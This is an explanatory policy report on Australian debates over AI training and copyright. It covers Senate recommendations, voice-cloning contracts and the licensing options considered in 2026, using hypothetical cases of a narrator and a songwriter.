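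Recommendation 10 would be the hardest to carry out. The guilds argued that a model can write a successful screenplay only because it has learned from successful screenplays, so the writers of those screenplays deserve continuing payments. Suppose a model learned from a million scripts and then generated one that earned a studio $1 million. If the studio split all of that money equally among the writers, they would get $1 per script. A scheme could instead pay more to the writers whose work had most influenced the new script, but somebody would have to measure that influence, and the committee did not propose a method.

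Creative groups were pleased all the same, and ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft* reflects the mood.

### Why Shoebridge thought the committee had missed the main problem

In his additional comments for the Australian Greens, Shoebridge complained that the committee had failed to address unfair contracts, which he called the key issue. Many witnesses had told the inquiry that companies were interpreting old contracts, some from before generative AI existed, as permission to train models on creative work or to clone a performer's voice.

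Recommendation 9 has a gap. A publisher that holds broad rights in a novel could license it to an AI company, disclose the deal and collect the fee. The developer would have done everything the committee asked, but the author might be neither paid nor consulted.

Voice actors had the most to complain about. Cooper Mortlock told an earlier hearing that the makers of a YouTube animation had abruptly cancelled the show and his contract. A year later, they released another episode using a voice he said was obviously an AI copy of his. Unions said actors had to sign onerous contracts covering the future use of their voices, and Amazon revealed it was testing AI narrators for audiobooks, according to AAP's *Google, Meta and Microsoft to weigh in on Australian AI*.

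Shoebridge raised this with Amazon on 16 August. He compared the position of a voice actor facing a global company to child labour, where society refuses to honour a contract even if the child willingly agreed to it. He argued that the public has an interest in stopping a powerful company from taking "an incredibly important personal attribute" and making money from it. Foster conceded that there "could be" such an interest, but said artists license their work in many ways, and that Monet probably did not want to end up on a pencil case. Her example differs from the voice actor's case because Monet died in 1926 and pencil cases do not compete with him for work.

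Levey said Audible does not allow anyone to depict a person's voice or likeness without consent. He also said it had no plans to change its current contracts. Sheldon read out terms covering "current" and "future forms of exploitation". How much the consent rule protects people therefore depends largely on whether Amazon would count signing such a contract as consent.

In Recommendation 2, Shoebridge called on the government to issue regulatory guidance to prevent companies from using creative contracts "unfairly and inappropriately" to acquire people's likenesses, personal attributes or works for AI.

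### A voice actor with an old contract

Suppose an actor narrated an audiobook in 2018 for a flat fee of $3,000. Her contract gave the publisher all rights in the recording, including future commercial uses. In 2026 the publisher uses the recording to clone her voice, and the clone narrates ten more books. She would have earned $30,000 at her old rate, but she gets nothing.

Copyright is little use to a narrator whose voice has been cloned, because the publisher owns the recording. It does not protect the sound of her voice either, although the Australian Association of Voice Actors told the inquiry that a voice is an actor's property just as code is Microsoft's. A famous actor might be able to sue if the clone misled listeners into thinking she had taken part, but most narrators are not famous.

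That leaves the contract, where the publisher will say "future forms" plainly includes AI. The actor will say she sold one performance, which the publisher could release in new formats, not the means to make others. An Australian court would ask what a reasonable person in their position would have understood the words to mean when they signed. She has a decent argument, since neither side is likely to have had a clone in mind in 2018, but she would have to pay for a court case against a company she may want to work for again.

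Guidance could help her a little, though it cannot change a contract or bind a court. A regulator could advise that general words about future technology do not amount to consent to cloning, and publish a model clause with a separate fee and time limit for cloning. Australia's existing law against unfair terms in standard-form contracts with small businesses may cover some self-employed narrators, and guidance could explain how it applies to AI. Companies that care about their reputation might then change their contracts, and unions could cite the guidance in negotiations.

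Parliament would have to pass a law to make cloning clauses invalid unless they are explicit, to give people a general right over their own voices, or to guarantee them payment. It would also need to decide whether the law applied to existing contracts. Companies would object that they had paid for broad rights, though a $3,000 fee for one audiobook seems unlikely to have been meant to cover eleven.

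Shoebridge's recommendation is much weaker than his argument, because he compares the practice to child labour, which the law bans, but recommends only guidance on fair contracts. The comparison is also strained, since an adult may sensibly choose to sell a clone of her voice if the price is right. A law requiring specific, paid consent would protect that choice and still stop the publisher in the example.

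### The government's reply in March 2026

The Australian Government (2026) answered all three copyright recommendations and Shoebridge's Recommendation 2 together, in less than a page. It repeated that it was not considering an exception that would let companies mine copyrighted text and data without permission. It also said the reference group had been working on licensing options, on how copyright applies to material people make with AI, and on cheaper ways to enforce copyright, perhaps through a small claims forum.

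The government made no specific promises about contracts. It did not commit to making developers disclose their training data or mention payment for AI outputs, although it left open the possibility of future consultation on other copyright issues. It listed Recommendation 2 under its measures for workers, but those measures deal with skills, training and general workplace law.

A small claims forum would help an illustrator who finds her drawing on a local company's website. It would help much less if an author suspects that an AI company has copied her book, because without disclosure she may have no evidence. The narrator with the 2018 contract knows who has her recording, but she signed away the copyright, so she would have no infringement claim.

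## Would the licensing options of 2026 give creators both consent and payment?

The options would mostly not give creators both. A voluntary licence is the only option in the Australian debate that lets every copyright owner refuse or name a price, but it pays nothing if AI companies never ask for one. The alternatives either override creators' refusal or protect only those who know how to object. The government had not chosen an option by early December 2026. It was still consulting, with draft legislation due in early 2027, according to Bansal (2026) in *AI is learning from creators’ work*.

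### From a free exception to a promise of control

*The copyright dilemma of AI* (2025) explains that the Productivity Commission's 2025 interim report proposed a new fair dealing defence for text and data mining. Text and data mining means copying works so that a computer can analyse them, and it includes AI training. Companies would not have had to ask or pay anyone, but they would still have had to show that their copying was fair, which is harder when the product competes with the original.

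The government ruled out any such exception on 26 October 2025, in Attorney-General Michelle Rowland's *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*. Rowland said the broad version that some technology companies wanted would let them use Australian work for free and without permission. By December the commission itself had changed its position. It thought it "premature" to change copyright law and wanted the government to watch developments for three years, according to York Park Group's *Copyright was built for humans. AI has changed the context*.

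That left the question of how anyone could legally train a model in Australia. *Copyright and AI* (Milicevic and Giles, 2025) lists the three options the government was considering: a statutory licence, a licence run by a collecting society (an organisation that licenses many creators' works at once and shares out the fees), and voluntary deals.

The AI companies kept lobbying. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei met Treasurer Jim Chalmers in April 2026 after asking to discuss barriers to AI training, "particularly copyright reform", according to briefing notes reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*.

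On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). His promise included control of the price, and he called anything less theft. Annabelle Herd, head of the record industry body ARIA, told AI companies to "get on with licensing", Jenke reported in *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'* (2026).

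If Albanese meant this literally, he had ruled out a statutory licence, which gives the artist no control over the use or the price. Yet Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* lists statutory licensing among the models still under consideration after the speech. The law firm also notes that the government wanted to "unlock AI training in Australia". Letting every artist refuse would make that hard to do quickly.

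### The consultation paper

On 15 September Senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential government consultation paper, *AI on Australian Terms*. It contained two options, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026):

- A licensing quota. Once an AI company had made financial deals with enough rights companies, it could train on any other Australian material that nobody had protected.
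- An extended collective licence. AI companies would sign deals with collecting societies and similar bodies, and those deals would also cover creators in the same industry who were not members.

Under both licensing options, creators who objected would have to "digitally protect" their work. The paper's key principles included compensation and control, but also certainty for AI companies.

Pocock said the plan "flips the protection on copyright". Michaelia Cash, the Coalition's shadow attorney-general, called it a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". She was nearly right, because either option would treat a creator's silence as consent, which current law does not. But her description leaves out that both options would pay at least some rights holders. Labor replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation.

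### The joint committee and Shoebridge's reply

The 2026 joint committee, on which Shoebridge has no seat, sent the government a letter of recommendations in October. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, which would mean ministers helped write advice addressed to them.

On 13 October Shoebridge called the committee captive and said copyright holders were right to fear an erosion of their rights. The leaked options gave them good reason for that fear. His claim that the committee was captive is harder to assess, because its final report on 24 November was more favourable to creators than the word would suggest. Recommendation 31 was to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid when companies train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that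 do not comply. According to Bansal, the committee also wanted transparency about training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses, an issue close to Shoebridge's 2024 complaint about unfair contracts.

But the committee did not explain how the payments would work. "Easier and fairer" could describe a voluntary market with better enforcement, or a compulsory scheme that nobody can leave. The vagueness may help explain why both big parties supported the recommendation. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) noted that the music industry still opposed any change. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, the music rights body APRA AMCOS welcomed one finding, that creators must keep control of their work.

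Shoebridge does not appear to have said publicly whether he would accept a statutory licence, an extended collective licence or a quota. Senator Sarah Hanson-Young, the Greens' arts spokesperson, has been more direct, accusing the government in September of "secretly consulting on how to appease big tech companies". The 2024 recommendations that Shoebridge supported do not make his position clear, since a company paying under a statutory licence has, in a sense, licensed the work. But he has argued, in the case of voice actors, that the public has an interest in stopping companies from taking a person's voice, so a compulsory fee would probably not satisfy him.

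### Five arrangements and one songwriter

| Arrangement | Who can refuse | Who sets the price | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence | Every copyright owner | The owner and the AI company | Owners who sign |
| Text and data mining exception | Nobody, if the copying meets the legal test | Nobody; the use is free | Nobody |
| Statutory licence | Nobody | The law, or a tribunal if the parties cannot agree | Eligible owners, usually through a collecting society |
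| Extended collective licence with opt-out | Owners who opt out | The collecting society and the AI company | Members, and non-members the society can find |
| Licensing quota with opt-out | Owners who opt out | The AI company and the rights companies it deals with | Only the rights companies that sign, and creators they pay |

Take a songwriter who releases her own music, owns all her copyrights and has never joined a collecting society. (Many songwriters have signed their rights to a publisher, in which case the publisher does the refusing.)

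Under voluntary licensing, an AI music company offers her $500 for her 40 songs. She can turn it down, ask for $5,000, or allow training on ten songs for one model only. The company can also walk away. If it copies her songs without asking, she has to find out and then sue, which few independent musicians can afford.

Under a text and data mining exception, the company doesn't need to contact her. She could argue in court that the copying was unfair, but she would have to pay lawyers to recover a protection she used to have automatically.

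A statutory licence would at least get a songwriter paid, but she could not refuse to let an AI company use her work, even if she thought no fee was worth it. Australian schools already copy text under a similar scheme, which works reasonably well because a class reading a photocopied chapter doesn't compete with the author. An AI company, however, might produce thousands of songs in the songwriter's style.

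In theory, the extended collective licence is better for a songwriter, since a society with a large catalogue can bargain harder than she can. However, the society's deal covers her too, and she may never hear about it. If she does, she needs a way to opt out that works. A robots.txt file, which lists the pages of a website that automated programs should leave alone, might protect the lyrics on her own site but not the copies on streaming services and fan pages. In a letter to Albanese, the News Media Alliance (2026) and other publishers' and creators' groups called such tools unworkable and said opt-outs had failed in the EU. An opt-out could also come too late, after an AI company had trained on her songs.

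The quota is the worst of the paid options for her. An AI company would sign with the biggest labels and publishers first, because each of those deals brings in a large catalogue. Once it has met the quota, it can train on her unprotected songs without paying her. A quota also weakens the bargaining position of the sellers who do get deals. If 60 rights companies want a deal and the quota is 20, each has a reason to accept a low price before the quota fills up.

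Payment might not satisfy a working songwriter. If a hypothetical A$10 million annual pool were shared equally among 124,000 rights holders, each would get about A$81 a year. That would be welcome to someone who wrote one song decades ago, but it would not cover a working songwriter's day in a recording studio, and she would have lost the right to say no. Dividing the pool by popularity would give successful writers more, but most people would get less than A$81.

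### Why AI companies want the law changed

The companies' best argument is that a licence covering every owner would replace an unknown legal risk with a known cost. Under current law, a company that trains in Australia cannot remove that risk by signing individual deals, however many it signs, because it cannot find every owner. AIIA (2025), a submission from the technology industry's lobby group, asked for certainty for both developers and rights holders and accepted that rights holders should get fair compensation.

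They also say Australia will lose investment. Anthropic linked a planned $21.6 billion investment to copyright certainty, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty*. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said in September that the company "isn't ready" to talk about training locally until it gets past the copyright barriers. The law firm Pinsent Masons agrees that the licensing rules will affect whether Australia can compete for large-scale AI computing.

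Copyright is not stopping all of that investment. By mid-September Anthropic had reportedly agreed to lease part of a proposed $32 billion data centre hub in Queensland. Unless the law changes, it is expected to use the site to run its Claude models for customers, not to train them. So the companies have a reasonable case that copyright law keeps training out of Australia, but a much weaker case that it keeps data centres out. The government ought to ask how many extra jobs training would bring, since those are the jobs it would gain by giving up creators' rights.

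In July AI companies proposed a fund for creatives. *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reported that the proposal had met resistance. Pocock alleged that ministers were considering a larger bargain, a copyright carve-out in return for at least $50 billion of data centres and roughly $350 million a year for the creative sector. He called it "the ultimate dirty deal". The government rejected his account.

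Shared among the same 124,000 people, the alleged $350 million would be about $2,800 each, and plenty of songwriters would take that. But novelists, journalists, illustrators and film-makers would want their share too. Under a fund, unlike a licence, an artist also can't withdraw her songs if she thinks the payment is too low.

### Why creative groups object

APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, says it is happy for companies to train AI models in Australia if they buy a licence. "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price," its chief executive, Dean Ormston, said. This works well for music, because one society can license a huge number of songs, but it helps less with the billions of blog posts, forum comments and amateur photographs that no society represents.

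The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, wrote to Albanese on 2 November opposing statutory licences, extended collective licences and quotas. It argued that voluntary licensing was developing on its own and that compulsory schemes would destroy it, since no company negotiates for something the law already lets it take. IT Brief Australia lists existing voluntary agreements between OpenAI and News Corp, between Google and the news agency AAP, and between the major record companies and various AI platforms.

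But APRA AMCOS complained to the joint committee that not one major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. This counts against the coalition's claim that the market has not failed. The market may be working for news publishers and record companies but not for songwriters. APRA AMCOS would blame the AI companies for refusing to pay, but a minister could just as easily use its complaint to justify a compulsory scheme. Stronger enforcement is the option that fits both groups' evidence, because a company has little reason to buy a licence if it expects no consequences for copying the songs.

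The coalition also argued that the proposals would breach international agreements, including Australia's free trade agreement with the United States. One persuasive example is a fund for Australians alone, which could break the rule that each country must treat the other's copyright owners no worse than its own. Opening the fund to Americans would avoid that problem but spread the money among far more people, so each would receive less than the hypothetical A$81.

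There may also be a constitutional problem. *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (Australasian Lawyer, 2026) reports that a former chair of the competition regulator, the ACCC, warned of a constitutional challenge and called for negotiated licences or court intervention instead. The obvious ground for a challenge is that the Commonwealth must provide "just terms" when it acquires property. The High Court would have to decide whether weakening a copyright counts as acquiring it.

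UNSW, a university in Sydney, published a proposed framework called Copyright Plus on 28 October. UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) describes the aim as a fairer deal "without turning back the clock on AI", which is more conciliatory than the coalition's aim. Copyright Plus should be judged, like the government's options, by whether the songwriter can refuse before a company copies her songs and whether she can afford to enforce her refusal.

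### If the training happens overseas

If the songwriter refuses a licence and an American company copies her songs onto servers in Virginia, American law decides whether the company infringed her copyright. One US court has found that training on lawfully acquired books did not itself breach copyright, though using pirated copies did. Her refusal under Australian law may therefore not affect the model, which the company can then sell to Australians.

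That also complicates the potential class action against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic that Shine Lawyers began investigating on 20 November. The firm's clients would have a much easier case if they could show that some of the copying happened in Australia.

Refusal still has some value because the companies want to train in Australia, which makes permission worth paying for. Parliament would give away that bargaining power if it let them train by default. An Australian right also matters if a chatbot reproduces the songwriter's lyrics for a user in Melbourne, because the songwriter could then complain about copying that took place in Australia.

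The Digital Creators Coalition warned of the opposite problem, that other countries might block models trained in Australia under weaker rules. The United States seems unlikely to do so, given the court's ruling on lawfully acquired books.

A bigger difficulty is that Recommendation 31 covers only companies training in Australia. A company that already trains overseas could avoid the fee by staying there, so the scheme might discourage the investment the government wants and raise little for creators. Parliament could instead require any company selling a model in Australia to disclose its training data and pay for Australian work, wherever it did the copying. Companies would oppose this much more strongly, and the government would have to reconcile it with its trade agreements, but it would cover the models Australians already use.
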